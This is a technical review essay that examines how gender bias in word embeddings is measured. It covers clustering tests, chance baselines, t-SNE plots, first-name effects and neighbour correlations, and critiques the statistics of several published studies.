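The 99.9% accuracy that Gonen and Goldberg found before debiasing is very weak evidence about gender, because choosing extreme words could produce it even in random data. Suppose each word in a vocabulary of 26,189 had a vector of 300 random numbers, and we took the 500 words at each end of any direction. If the scores along that direction follow a bell curve, the averages of the two groups would be almost five standard deviations apart along it, while the groups would overlap completely in every direction perpendicular to it. K-means should separate the groups almost perfectly, because no other difference in the data would be nearly as large.

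Removing the chosen direction from the random vectors would leave nothing to distinguish the groups, and the accuracy would fall to about 51%. In the news embedding, debiasing reduced it only to 92.5%. Words that differ along the gender direction must therefore also differ in other ways, and the selection procedure cannot create those other differences.

Results for lists of different lengths also suggest that extreme words did not inflate the score after debiasing. If they had, the shortest lists, which hold the most extreme words, should have clustered best. *Double-Hard Debias* reports that hard-debiased GloVe scored 59.0% with 100 words from each side, 62.1% with 500 and 68.1% with 1,000. Word2vec scored 79.5%, 74.3% and 79.8%, with no clear trend.

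But real word vectors, unlike random ones, have directions that are related to one another. Words at opposite ends of a line from "winter" to "summer" would probably differ in many other ways too, so they might still cluster after someone removed that line. Running the same test on a few directions unrelated to gender would show how much of the 92.5% is specific to gender. Gonen and Goldberg report no such control, which would be the most useful addition to their experiment.

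Gonen (2022), in the lecture *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, claims that debiasing hides information that a program can still recover, and that "most of the bias information is still recoverable". Despite the complaint about labels, the projection scores from before debiasing are the right labels for testing this claim, because they are what the method set out to remove. Checking a reconstruction of a deleted passage likewise requires the original. K-means does not use the scores, so they cannot leak into the clusters. Human ratings would suit a different question, about stereotypes.

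The claim that gender can be recovered after debiasing still holds, at least for strongly gendered words. The classifier is better evidence for this than the clustering, because its result repeats well and it uses 5,000 words, about a fifth of the filtered word2vec vocabulary, while the clustering uses only 4%.

Calling the recovered information bias requires further justification. This is easy to give for "sassy", which many people apply mainly to women. It is harder for "knee_surgery", which probably leans male because news stories about knee surgery are often about male athletes. That association reflects news coverage more than a stereotype.

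The experiment also doesn't show that occupation words form gendered clusters. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that words like "receptionist", "hairdresser" and "captain" still group with others of the same implied gender, but their evidence for occupations comes from a separate test that counts each profession's neighbours.

### The Dutch repetition

Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis (2020), in *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings*, repeated the clustering in six static embeddings of Dutch. They could not use "hij" ("he") and "zij" ("she") as the gender pair because "zij" also means "they", so the difference between the two words would mix gender with number. After trying other pairs, including the words for "boy" and "girl", they chose "man" and "vrouw" ("woman"). They otherwise followed the English design, with 500 words from each side and a translated version of hard debiasing.

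| Dutch embedding | Before | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| COW, small | 100% | 100% |
| COW, big | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Sonar, 160 numbers per word | 100% | 100% |
| Sonar, 320 numbers per word | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| NLPL word2vec | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis regard this as a match with the English results, and it does match on the main point, that hard debiasing did not break up the groups. But cluster accuracy fell by at least seven points in English, whereas it barely changed in five of the Dutch embeddings. The WEAT scores for the same embeddings did change. In the small COW embedding, the effect size for mathematics and arts fell from 1.759 to 0.947 while cluster accuracy stayed at 100%.

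Such perfect stability is a little suspicious. It means the two lists differ greatly in some way that removing the direction hardly changes, and that difference need not be gender. For example, the line from "man" to "vrouw" might also separate common words from rare ones, or words from one type of text from those of another. The accuracy figures would be the same in either case.

In FastText, by contrast, the most gendered words did not cluster by gender even before debiasing, so choosing such words makes separation likely but does not guarantee it. Some larger difference between the words must have determined the clusters, possibly spelling, since FastText builds its vectors partly from strings of letters inside words. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis take the drop from 61.1% to 60.5% as a sign that hard debiasing can reduce clustering, but the drop is six words out of 1,000, and a different choice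 of starting centres could have the same effect.

Their paper also plots the FastText words in two dimensions, and they describe the male and female words as grouped together both before and after debiasing. The k-means clusters matched the gender labels for only about 61% of the same words.

### Reading t-SNE and UMAP plots

Papers on this subject often show such plots, and Gonen and Goldberg include a pair for each embedding, before and after debiasing. They made theirs with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a flat page so that near neighbours stay near. The colours come from the gender labels, so a reader sees two clouds and takes the gap between them as a measure of how separate the words are.

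The width of that gap can mislead. T-SNE begins by calculating, for each word $i$, how strongly every other word $j$ counts as its neighbour:

$$p_{j \mid i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two word vectors, and $\sigma_i$ sets the width of word $i$'s neighbourhood. The program then moves the points around until their closeness on the page matches these numbers as well as possible.

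Adding the same constant to every squared distance does not change the plot, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. It may change the data a great deal, though. If the squared distance is 1 between words in the same group and 2 between words in different groups, words in different groups are 41% further apart than words in the same group. Adding 100 to every squared distance shrinks this difference to 0.5%, but t-SNE still draws the same two clouds.

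Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce any well-clustered t-SNE plot. They also show that nearly identical data can produce very different plots. They started with 200 points at equal distances from one another, changed the distances by no more than 1%, and got strikingly different plots. High-dimensional data are often similar to this example, with most pairs of points at about the same distance. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE does display clusters when the data contain round, well-separated ones, so a plot with two clouds may well be accurate, but a reader can't tell from the plot alone.

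A plot without visible clusters is no more reliable as evidence that debiasing worked. *Double-Hard Debias* and Ding and colleagues both present t-SNE plots in which male-labelled and female-labelled words mix after treatment, and *Double-Hard Debias* takes the mixing as a sign that the embedding encodes less gender information. Bergam and colleagues tested how easily such mixing can arise, using vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 specially placed points halved the separation of the topics in the plot without changing the articles' own vectors.

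UMAP, a newer method widely used for the same purpose, has similar problems. In preliminary tests by Bergam and colleagues, it showed much the same clusters for real genetic data and for an altered copy whose clusters were far weaker. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) warns against taking such plots at face value and calls for experimental checks.

In the 2019 study, cluster accuracy provides such a check, because k-means was run on the word vectors, not the plotted positions. The Dutch FastText result shows why both the plot and cluster accuracy can be useful. The t-SNE method is designed to preserve small neighbourhoods, while k-means fits two compact groups, so words could be near others with the same gender label without forming two groups overall. Counting the labels among each word's nearest neighbours in the full embedding would test this directly.

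## Clustering and neighbour tests on occupation words alone

Few of the thousand words that Gonen and Goldberg clustered name an occupation. Yarrabelly and colleagues repeated the clustering with only occupation words, used gender labels from people instead of from the embedding, and got scores close to what random labels would give. Gonen and Goldberg also tested occupations separately. They counted the gendered words near each one and found a strong association with gender. Both results can be right, because occupation words can have gendered neighbours without splitting into two clusters by gender.

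### The profession clustering

Yarrabelly and colleagues used crowd workers' ratings, collected by Bolukbasi and colleagues, to pick the 50 occupations rated most male and the 50 rated most female. They lacked the computing power for a large body of text, so they trained word2vec on Fil9, a small extract of Wikipedia. Nine of the hundred words were missing from the vocabulary, which left 46 male-labelled and 45 female-labelled words. They sorted these 91 words into two clusters with k-means and averaged the cluster accuracy over 15 runs.

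They compared the untreated embedding with three existing debiasing methods and four treatments of their own:

- Merging gendered pairs turns "he" and "she", and every other pair on a list, into a single word throughout the training text.
- Masking names replaces common American first names with one marker. The list contains names with more than 10,000 occurrences in US Social Security records since 1880.
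- Explicit gender encoding adds a training task, in which the program has to tell from a word's vector whether the word is male, female or neutral by definition.
- The last treatment combines masked names with explicit gender encoding.

| Embedding | Cluster accuracy | Reported spread (points) | Words matched, of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated word2vec | 58.0% | 2.8 | 52.8 |
| Hard debiasing | 58.3% | 2.1 | 53.1 |
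| Double-hard debiasing | 57.1% | 2.6 | 52.0 |
| RAN-Debias, which also moves a word away from gendered neighbours | 55.4% | 3.7 | 50.4 |
| Gendered pairs merged | 59.7% | 1.7 | 54.3 |
| Names masked | 58.4% | 3.6 | 53.1 |
| Explicit gender encoding | 57.4% | 1.1 | 52.3 |
| Names masked and explicit gender encoding | 51.6% | 0.5 | 46.9 |

Yarrabelly and colleagues conclude that Gonen and Goldberg were right that bias survives in debiased embeddings, since most methods barely changed the score. They regard the 51.6% score as a profound improvement. Both conclusions depend on what an embedding with no gender information would score.

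### The chance level for 91 words

Yarrabelly and colleagues expect an unbiased embedding to score close to 50%, and *Double-Hard Debias* also treats 50% as the score for random clusters. That baseline is too low, because the clusters are matched to genders in whichever of the two possible ways gives the higher score.

Suppose a coin flip decides which cluster each of $n$ words goes into, and $m$ words match their labels under one of the two matchings. Then $n - m$ words match under the other, and the accuracy is

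$$\frac{\max(m,\, n-m)}{n} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|m - n/2|}{n}$$

The count $m$ averages $n/2$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. A quantity that follows a bell curve lies on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations from its centre. The expected accuracy is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

For 1,000 words this gives 51.3%, so the difference from 50% hardly matters in the 2019 test. For 91 words it gives 54.2%. A score of 50% isn't possible with 91 words, since the better matching always gets at least 46 of them right, or 50.5%.

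Single random splits of 91 words vary around this average by about three percentage points, and about one in seven matches 53 words (58.2%) or more. The lowest score that fewer than one in twenty random splits reach is 56 words (61.5%). All eight averages in the study are below that.

The 58.0% average is probably weak evidence of gender grouping, or none. The 15 runs share the same words, labels and training text, so k-means may find much the same split each time, in which case their average is little better evidence than a single run. If the runs were independent random splits, their average would rarely differ from 54.2% by more than a point or two, and 58.0% would be clear evidence of some gender grouping.

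This undercuts the first conclusion. Hard debiasing barely changed the score, at 58.3% against 58.0%, a difference of about a quarter of one word. In the 2019 test, so little change would have meant that debiasing had failed, because the words started out in two clearly gendered clusters. In this test the words were not clearly clustered by gender to begin with, so hard debiasing had almost nothing to remove. RAN-Debias lowered the score by 2.6 points, less than the reported spread of either figure.

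The 51.6% is harder to dismiss as noise because it lies well outside the spread of the untreated score. But it is also below the chance average, and about a third of all random splits score that low or lower. Scoring below 54% does not make a clustering less gendered than chance in any useful sense. At most, the combined treatment removed the faint signal that the untreated embedding may have had.

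### The published clusters

Yarrabelly and colleagues print the full clusters for the combined treatment, with labels, so readers can check the score. One cluster contains 27 male-labelled and 19 female-labelled words, and the other contains 19 male and 26 female. The better matching of clusters to genders gets 53 of the 91 words right, which is 58.2%, not the reported 51.6%. This is practically the same as the score for the untreated embedding.

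If the reported spread of 0.5 points is a standard deviation, a run that scored 58.2% cannot have been among the 15. The list may come from a separate run, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, the study's example clusters don't show its one large improvement.

The researchers say these clusters show no sign of gender stereotypes, which seems fair because the V-measure of the published split is only about 0.02. But an untreated embedding that scores 58.0% would look much the same.

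Yarrabelly and colleagues infer from a plot that gender had linked "hairdresser" to "nanny", while a shared field of work links "receptionist" to "bookkeeper". The published clusters don't support this inference, since all four words are in the same group. However, k-means with two clusters is too coarse to refute the plot, because two words can move apart and still share a cluster.

Occupations in the same field sometimes seem to cluster together. "Teacher", "educator", "tutor" and "instructor" are all in one cluster, and "senator", "legislator" and "lawmaker" are all in the other. There are many exceptions, such as "colonel", which is in a different cluster from "sergeant", "lieutenant" and "commander".

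### Labels from a forced top fifty

Most of the male labels in the list, such as "trucker", "plumber", "boxer" and "sergeant", are unsurprising. The female labels include "nurse", "receptionist" and "nanny", but also "radiologist", "undersecretary", "dermatologist", "treasurer", "naturalist" and "mediator". Probably few people picture a woman when they hear "undersecretary", unless they are reacting to the word "secretary" in it.

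A fixed quota probably explains these labels. The design requires 50 female occupations, whether or not raters thought that many were female. Once the clear cases run out, the remaining places have to go to words that raters considered nearly neutral, and one or two of the ten people rating each word can decide whether it is included.

Other labels have different problems. The 2016 study counted "ballerina" and "maid" as gendered by definition, so it exempted them from neutralising. "Hooker" has a female label, but it is also a rugby position, and in an encyclopedia the word probably refers more often to rugby players.

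Bad labels lower the score, but they can explain only part of the gap between 58.0% and the 99.9% that Gonen and Goldberg found in an untreated embedding. If 20 of the 91 labels were no better than coin flips, an algorithm that sorted every other word perfectly by gender would still get about 89% right on average. More than four in five labels would have to be random to bring a perfect sorting down to 58%.

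The choice of words and labels probably explains much of the rest. The 2019 test selected words with extreme projection scores and labelled them by those same scores, which almost guaranteed a near-perfect result before debiasing. Human ratings of occupations don't guarantee such a result, and occupations also differ in field, status and the kind of text that mentions them.

The corpus is also small. Yarrabelly and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the vectors slightly worse, but the effect may be larger than that. In their untreated embedding, the twenty words nearest to "nanny" include "roseanne", "baywatch" and "jughead". *The Nanny* was an American sitcom of the 1990s, and in this text the word seems to be associated with television as much as with childcare. With more text, "nanny" would appear in more contexts about the job. Clustering the same 91 words in the Google News embedding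 would take minutes and show how much the corpus matters, but the study doesn't do this.

### First names as carriers of gender

Yarrabelly and colleagues' main claim about static embeddings is that their bias comes more from first names than from words like "he" and "she". This is reasonable, since texts often name the people whose jobs they describe.

Dev and Phillips noticed that many of the most gendered words in their Wikipedia embedding were names, and described names as masked carriers of gender bias. They also tried to neutralise the text by swapping each occurrence of a word from 75 gendered pairs for its partner with a probability of one half. An embedding trained on the altered text still had some gender structure, which they attribute to indicators that the swapping had missed. Names can also act like gendered words when programs judge whether one sentence follows from another.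 *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports that an effect of gendered words on these programs also appears with 64 common American first names.

So names do carry gender. Yarrabelly and colleagues have two results that bear on whether names matter more than pronouns for occupations. Merging the gendered pairs, which leaves the names in the text, gave 59.7%, while masking the names, which leaves the pronouns, gave 58.4%. Because masking did slightly better, the researchers say that names are "perhaps more potent and silent carriers of bias".

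The difference is about one word in 91. With spreads of 1.7 and 3.6 points, it could easily be noise. Both scores are also slightly above the 58.0% of the untreated embedding. If names were the main source of gendered clusters, masking them should have lowered the score. But a score that starts so near chance has almost no room to fall, so the experiment could not have supported the claim or counted against it.

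The study's design also has a gap. Names and pronouns often occur together and carry the same information, so removing one may change little while the other remains. Testing this would take a fourth embedding, trained on text with the names masked and the pairs merged. The study's combined treatment instead combines masking with explicit gender encoding.

Yarrabelly and colleagues also rely on the neighbours of "nanny". In the untreated embedding, these include "boyfriend", "housewife" and "aunt". After explicit gender encoding alone, the nearest are "polly", "tillie", "lizzie" and "gilda". The researchers infer that the remaining bias comes from names, but the added training task may have produced this pattern by itself. The task labels every word outside a fixed list of gendered words as neutral, including first names. Training would then push "nanny" away from "aunt", which is on the female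 side, but not from "polly", which is labelled neutral like "nanny". The researchers' measure of biased neighbours also fell from 0.65 to exactly 0 for this embedding, even though the nearest neighbours of "nanny" were now women's names, so the measure evidently does not count names.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran a stronger test. They paired 2,500 male first names with 2,500 female ones, matching names that were similar in frequency and in how strongly they were tied to their gender. If "James" were paired with a rare name like "Sybil", then after swapping, "Sybil" would appear mostly in contexts about men and take on the same associations. They then swapped the names and other gendered words in each training document with a 50% chance. Swapping both together also avoids a problem in earlier methods, which left a pronoun unchanged if it referred to a named person, so a sentence about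 Tom, a powerful executive, kept its "he".

They repeated the test with the 1,000 most gendered words and scored the clusters with the V-measure, which fell from almost 1 to 0.420 for an embedding trained on a news archive and to 0.609 for one trained on Wikipedia. No other method they tried lowered it nearly as much. When they added the same 5,000 names to hard debiasing as extra pairs to equalise, the V-measure fell by only 11% and 1%, so the longer word list does not explain the improvement. Making the change before training seems to matter, because once an embedding is trained, the names have already affected the vectors of the words around them.

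V-measure drops steeply as soon as a few words are in the wrong cluster, so reductions of 58% and 39% reflect fairly small changes in the clusters. If the errors are spread evenly over the two clusters, a V-measure of 0.420 corresponds to a cluster accuracy of about 86%, and 0.609 to about 92%. The words still grouped largely by gender. A classifier could also recover the gender label of 88.9% of the most gendered words in the Wikipedia embedding.

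Two features of the test make the size of the effect uncertain. Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran k-means on positions in a t-SNE plot instead of on the word vectors. They also lowercased all words, and the most gendered words in a lowercased embedding probably include first names, as Dev and Phillips found. If names were among the 1,000 words, swapping them would mix the clusters directly, regardless of any effect on the other words. The result is good evidence that names help keep the most gendered words clustered, but it doesn't settle whether they do the same for occupation words alone.

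### The neighbour score for occupations

Gonen and Goldberg took a different approach to occupations, without any clusters. For each occupation $w$, they found the $k$ words nearest to it in the debiased embedding and counted how many had leaned male before debiasing. With $N_k(w)$ for the set of nearest words, the neighbour score is

$$n(w) = \frac{\text{number of words in } N_k(w) \text{ that originally leaned male}}{k}$$

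They then correlated this score with the occupation's own projection score from before debiasing. A correlation of 1 would mean that an occupation's neighbours predict exactly how far it used to lean, and 0 would mean that they don't help predict it at all. The target words are all occupations, but the neighbours can be any words in the vocabulary, so "clinic" or "patient" can count towards the score of "nurse".

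| Embedding | Occupations, before | Occupations, after | Whole vocabulary, before | Whole vocabulary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, hard debiasing | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | 0.820 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

The "before" figure for gender-neutral GloVe comes from ordinary GloVe trained on the same text. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two scores have in common. For occupations, hard debiasing lowered this share from 56% to 37%, a real reduction, but most of the association remains. Gender-neutral training lowered it only from 67% to 63%. With around 300 occupations, a change that small could be sampling error.

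The neighbour test avoids several weaknesses of the profession clustering. It uses the whole range of occupations instead of a fixed top fifty, and it gives each a graded score, so a word like "radiologist" can count as nearly neutral. It also works on large, widely used embeddings. But its labels come from the embedding, so it measures whether old associations survive, not whether people share them.

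The figures before debiasing are high partly for a geometric reason. If an occupation leans 0.08 towards "he" and a neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to it, the neighbour would be expected to lean half as far, 0.04, even if the embedding had no other structure. In 300 dimensions, such neighbours would vary around that value by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so 79% of them would lean male. The same would happen with any other direction, even one unrelated to gender. Hard debiasing removes this effect, because the gender direction no longer influences which words are nearest. The correlation of 0.606 after debiasing must therefore come from other directions, which makes it more informative than the size of the drop.

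Using the 100 nearest neighbours, Ding and colleagues got nearly identical results for GloVe, with a correlation of 0.820 for the ordinary embedding and 0.793 for the gender-neutral one. They describe the correlation as comparing neighbour scores before and after debiasing, but that would give exactly 1 for an untreated embedding, so they presumably calculated the same thing as Gonen and Goldberg. Their other results allow a comparison between the neighbour test and the clustering of the 1,000 most gendered words.

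| Treatment of GloVe | Cluster accuracy, 1,000 words | Neighbour correlation, occupations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.820 |
| Gender-preserving debiasing | 100% | 0.810 |
| Half-sibling regression | 94.1% | 0.680 |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | 85.6% | 0.793 |
| Hard debiasing | 80.5% | 0.716 |
| Ding and colleagues' best method on clusters | 79.1% | 0.710 |

The two tests give different results about which treatments work. Half-sibling regression, which predicts the gender information in neutral words from gendered words and subtracts it, leaves the clusters almost intact but has the lowest neighbour correlation. Gender-neutral GloVe breaks up the clusters somewhat more but barely affects the neighbours.

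Ravfogel and colleagues found the largest disagreement between the clustering and neighbour tests. Their method trains a classifier to predict gender labels, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this 35 times. It reduced the V-measure of the two clusters from 1 to almost 0. The neighbour correlation for occupations fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, which is higher than the 0.606 that hard debiasing left in the news embedding.

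### Why neighbours show gender when two clusters do not

K-means with two clusters divides all the words with a single boundary, so gender shows up in the result only if it lines up with that boundary. A neighbour score depends on each word's nearest neighbours, so it can detect many small gendered groups even if they are scattered across the embedding.

Yarrabelly and colleagues describe something like this in their plots, where occupations form "mini-clusters" around words such as "teacher", "nurse", "commander" and "pastor". Forcing such groups into two clusters combines groups that have little in common.

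To see how large the effect can be, suppose a long list of words comes from 20 equally large fields of work. In ten fields, 80% of the words have a male label, and in the other ten, 80% have a female label. The fields are far apart in the embedding space, and their positions have nothing to do with gender. K-means puts each whole field into one of two clusters, effectively at random.

If $m$ of the 20 fields end up in the cluster that matches their majority label, the accuracy under that matching is

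$$\frac{0.8\,m + 0.2\,(20 - m)}{20}$$

With the better of the two matchings, this averages about 55%, close to what Yarrabelly and colleagues found. Any word's neighbours come from its own field, so 80% of them have the field's majority label. The correlation between a word's own label and the share of male-labelled words among its neighbours is 0.6.

That figure is close to 0.606 only by coincidence, since the 80% is made up. But the example shows that the same set of words can have a near-chance clustering score and a strong neighbour correlation. It also shows that the neighbour correlation can be high even when gender played no part in placing the words, since the invented words are near each other only because they belong to the same field.

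If words from science and engineering originally leaned male, "chemist" will still count as male by its neighbours after any treatment that leaves it among other science words. Ravfogel and colleagues raise this problem in a footnote and say that the result need not be bias. A treatment that reduced the neighbour correlation to zero would probably have to move "chemist" away from words about chemistry.

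## Clusters found first and named afterwards

In the clustering tests described so far, researchers labelled words male or female and then checked whether two clusters matched the labels. Other researchers cluster the words first and then work out what the clusters contain. This avoids having to find exactly fifty female occupations, and it can reveal groupings nobody thought to look for. But researchers have to name the clusters themselves, because k-means doesn't, and people can usually think of a name for almost any list of words.

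Four studies of gender clustered words first and named the clusters afterwards. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) clustered American first names and common words separately, then looked for links between the two. *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains* (Chaloner and Maldonado, 2019) clustered whole vocabularies from news, Twitter, biomedical papers and GAP, a small set of Wikipedia extracts with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings: A Comprehensive Analysis of Frequency, Syntax, and Semantics* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) clustered frequent words from a GloVe embedding of web text. *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language* (Chang and McKeown, 2019) clustered words that writers used unusually often about women or about men, in celebrity news and in student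 reviews of computer science professors.

| Study | Words clustered | Clusters | Who or what named them | Source of the gender labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinger and colleagues | First names; 30,000 frequent lower-case words | 12; 64 | Nobody | Birth records for the names |
| Chaloner and Maldonado | Four whole vocabularies | 3,000 each, 100 for GAP | Nobody | Similarity to words like "she" and "he" |
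| Caliskan and colleagues | 1,000 female-leaning and 1,000 male-leaning words | 11 for each gender | The researchers | Similarity to words like "she" and "he" |
| Chang and McKeown | Gender-associated words from news; from reviews | 45; 16 | A program | Word counts in the texts |

### Where the occupation words ended up

Caliskan and colleagues gave their male clusters names such as Big Tech, Engineering and Electronics, Sports, and War and Violence. Their female clusters included Beauty and Appearance, Cooking and Kitchen, Health and Relationships, and two made up of sexual terms. The researchers conclude that the male clusters include more roles and fields of work, while the female clusters are more about appearance, the kitchen and sex.

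The printed word lists support the point about roles. By a rough count, the male lists contain about two dozen words for jobs or offices, including "engineer", "developer", "coach", "minister" and "CEO". The female lists contain about a dozen, including "nurse", "therapist", "teacher", "designer" and "singer". Most of these words are scattered among words for their subjects, such as "soldier" with "combat" and "nurse" with "clinic", and neither side has a cluster of occupations.

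The clusters are also gendered by design. Caliskan and colleagues scored each word by comparing its similarity to eight female words and eight male words, then split the words into female-associated and male-associated lists. K-means divided each list separately by subject, so no cluster could contain words from both.

These are the most frequent words with an effect size above 0.50, although the abstract describes them as the top words associated with each gender. Among the 10,000 most frequent words in the embedding, 2,686 pass this threshold for male association and 1,229 for female. The male list therefore fills up sooner and its words are more common, which could explain some of the difference in subjects.

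Capital letters also shaped the clusters. In lower case, "nurse" is in Health and Relationships, but with a capital it is in Web Article Titles, next to "Teacher" and "Yoga". The word "captain" is in Sports, while "Captain" is in Male Names, along with "CEO" and "Mayor". The researchers attribute this to the capitals in web headlines. Capitalisation also explains why sexual terms form two clusters, since one has the capitalised words and the other has the rest. An embedding that ignored capitals might have produced a single cluster of these terms.

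Occupations did form a category of their own in the study by Swinger and colleagues. Their program found the three words in each category that were most closely linked to each group of names. For a group of names $X_i$ and a category $A_j$, it scored a word $w$ by

$$(\bar{X}_i - \mu) \cdot (w - \bar{A}_j)$$

where $\bar{X}_i$ is the average vector of the names, $\mu$ is the average over all twelve groups, and $\bar{A}_j$ is the average vector of the category. Subtracting the category average leaves what distinguishes "nurse" from other jobs. The program clustered the names without using anyone's gender, and the researchers added the percentage of girls among babies with those names afterwards. The table compares some of the results for the ordinary Google News embedding and its hard-debiased version.

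| Embedding | Example names | Female births | Linked words in the job category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Janice, Jeanette | 98% | registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman |
| Ordinary | Dashaun, Jamell | 5% | cab driver, jailer, schoolboy |
| Ordinary | Keith, Gabe | 4% | pitchman, retired, pundit |
| Hard-debiased | Denise, Audrey | 99% | professor emeritus, registered nurse, adjunct professor |
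| Hard-debiased | Evelyn, Eula | 80% | lifelong resident, postmaster, homemaker |
| Hard-debiased | Brian, Ernie | 5% | none significant |

After debiasing, "registered nurse" and "homemaker" are still associated with mostly female names, but so are "professor emeritus" and "postmaster". The two most male groups of names have no significant links in any category. Men's names no longer have typical jobs, so the gendered job groups did not survive intact.

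Many of the remaining links look like signs of national origin or age. "Mathematician" and "physicist" are linked to a group of names that is 54% female and is also linked to "synagogue", "vodka" and "rubles". "Eighth grader" is linked to names whose average year of birth is 1989. Race matters in the ordinary embedding too. The two groups of men's names in the table are linked to different jobs, and the group linked to "cab driver" and "jailer" has a much higher share of Black people.

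### Testing words after choosing them

A program that searches thousands of words for the ones most strongly linked to women will always find some. To allow for this, Swinger and colleagues repeated the search 10,000 times, each time after rotating all the word vectors at random. The rotation keeps the words' positions relative to one another but breaks any connection with the names. They counted a link as significant only if the random searches rarely found one as strong, after correcting for the number of links tested. The ordinary Google News embedding had 235 significant links.

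Chaloner and Maldonado also listed the 20 most male and 20 most female words in each cluster and tested the difference with the association test WEAT. The p-value was below 0.001 for every cluster in all four embeddings.

That result was guaranteed. WEAT's test shuffles the words between the two lists and counts how often the shuffled lists differ more than the original ones. The original lists were the top and bottom of a ranking by the same score, so no shuffle can produce a larger difference. A cluster of words about rainfall would also pass, even if every word leaned slightly male, because the "female" list would contain the least male words.

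The effect sizes have the same problem. They averaged 1.89 for the Google News embedding, and the maximum for two lists of equal length is 2. This embedding has three million entries, so its 3,000 clusters average about 1,000 entries each. If the gender scores within a cluster were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the top and bottom 20 of 1,000 would differ by an effect size of about 1.98. For GAP, with about 74 words per cluster, the expected value would be about 1.85, and the reported value is 1.67. Uneven cluster sizes would lower these expected values somewhat, but the reported effects are no larger than selection alone could produce.

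The word lists are more informative than the tests. In one news cluster about food, the male words include "juicy_steaks" and "Philly_Cheesesteak", while the female words include "bake_brownies" and "decorate_cupcakes". The shared subject can't explain this difference. But few of the printed examples are jobs. Many are people's names or hashtags, and one GAP cluster is a list of words ending in "-ed". Chaloner and Maldonado acknowledge that the method mixes harmless associations with harmful ones, and propose having experts judge the lists.

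### How the number of clusters changes the pattern

K-means always returns the number of clusters the researcher requests ($k$), whether or not the data contain any. In an invented example, ten occupations have these positions on a line: "nurse" (0), "midwife" (1), "nanny" (2), "receptionist" (6), "bookkeeper" (7), "accountant" (9), "manager" (10), "plumber" (16), "roofer" (17) and "welder" (18). The first five have female labels and the last five male labels. The table shows the best clusters for three values of $k$, with the sum of squared distances from each word to the centre of its cluster.

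| $k$ | Clusters | Squared distance | Names a reader might choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nurse to manager; plumber to welder | 98 | Women's jobs; men's jobs |
| 3 | nurse to nanny; receptionist to manager; plumber to welder | 14 | Care; office; building |
| 4 | As for 3, but with receptionist and bookkeeper apart from accountant and manager | 5 | Care; women's office jobs; men's office jobs; building |

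A gender split appears at $k = 2$ and $k = 4$ but not at $k = 3$, although the word vectors are the same each time. The clusters could also be named without reference to gender. The two at $k = 2$ could be "indoor work" and "building work", and the two office clusters at $k = 4$ could be "support staff" and "senior staff". A reader who is looking for gender will probably choose the gendered names.

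A common way to choose $k$ is the elbow method, which plots the squared distance against $k$ and takes the point where the curve flattens. For the ten occupations, the squared distance is about 400 with one cluster and 98, 14 and 5 with two, three and four, so one person could put the bend at 2 and another at 3. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, points out that elbow plots look much alike even for data without clusters. Eight automatic versions of the method found between four and six clusters in evenly scattered points, where the right answer is one.

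Schubert recommends older criteria with a better theoretical basis. One is a corrected Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra cluster and gave the right number in all five test data sets. Even a good criterion may not settle how many clusters to use, though. In data generated from 25 groups, 8 clusters gave the largest improvement and 25 gave the finest useful division, and Schubert thinks both could have their uses.

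Caliskan and colleagues chose 11 clusters with the elbow method, then confirmed the choice by reading the clusters for different values of $k$. They kept 11 because the clusters were cohesive and each could be labelled with a single concept. Since this choice depended partly on how easy the clusters were to name, the ease of naming them is weak evidence that the embedding is organised around those concepts.

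The choice of words matters as much as the choice of $k$. Swinger and colleagues found no cluster of Asian-American first names, even with many clusters, but a largely Asian cluster appeared when they used surnames. When they sampled first names in proportion to the population, the clusters split mostly by gender and age, and a cluster could consist entirely of people called Michael.

### The word intrusion task

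*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test of whether a group of words makes sense to people. In this test, called word intrusion, a person sees several words from one group and one from elsewhere, in random order, and has to pick out the one that doesn't belong.

Suppose a cluster contains "nurse", "midwife", "paramedic" and "pharmacist", and the intruder is "plumber". Most people would pick out "plumber" because the other four jobs are in health care. If the cluster were "nurse", "senator", "roofer" and "librarian", they would have to guess, and one in five would be right by chance.

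Now suppose the cluster is "nurse", "receptionist", "hairdresser" and "nanny", and the intruder is again "plumber". People would probably pick it out, perhaps because the other jobs are stereotypically female or perhaps because plumbing is the only building trade, and the score would be the same in both cases. "Barber" would be a better intruder for testing gender.

Chang and McKeown showed judges four words from a cluster and one intruder from outside it. In celebrity news, the judges found the intruder 53% of the time over all clusters and 73% of the time in the eight tightest ones. In the professor reviews, the figures were 49% and 60%. All four are well above the 20% expected by chance. If the judges either recognised the intruder or guessed at random, 53% means they recognised it about 41% of the time. Agreement between the judges was low, at 0.31 for all celebrity clusters and 0.21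 for all professor clusters, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

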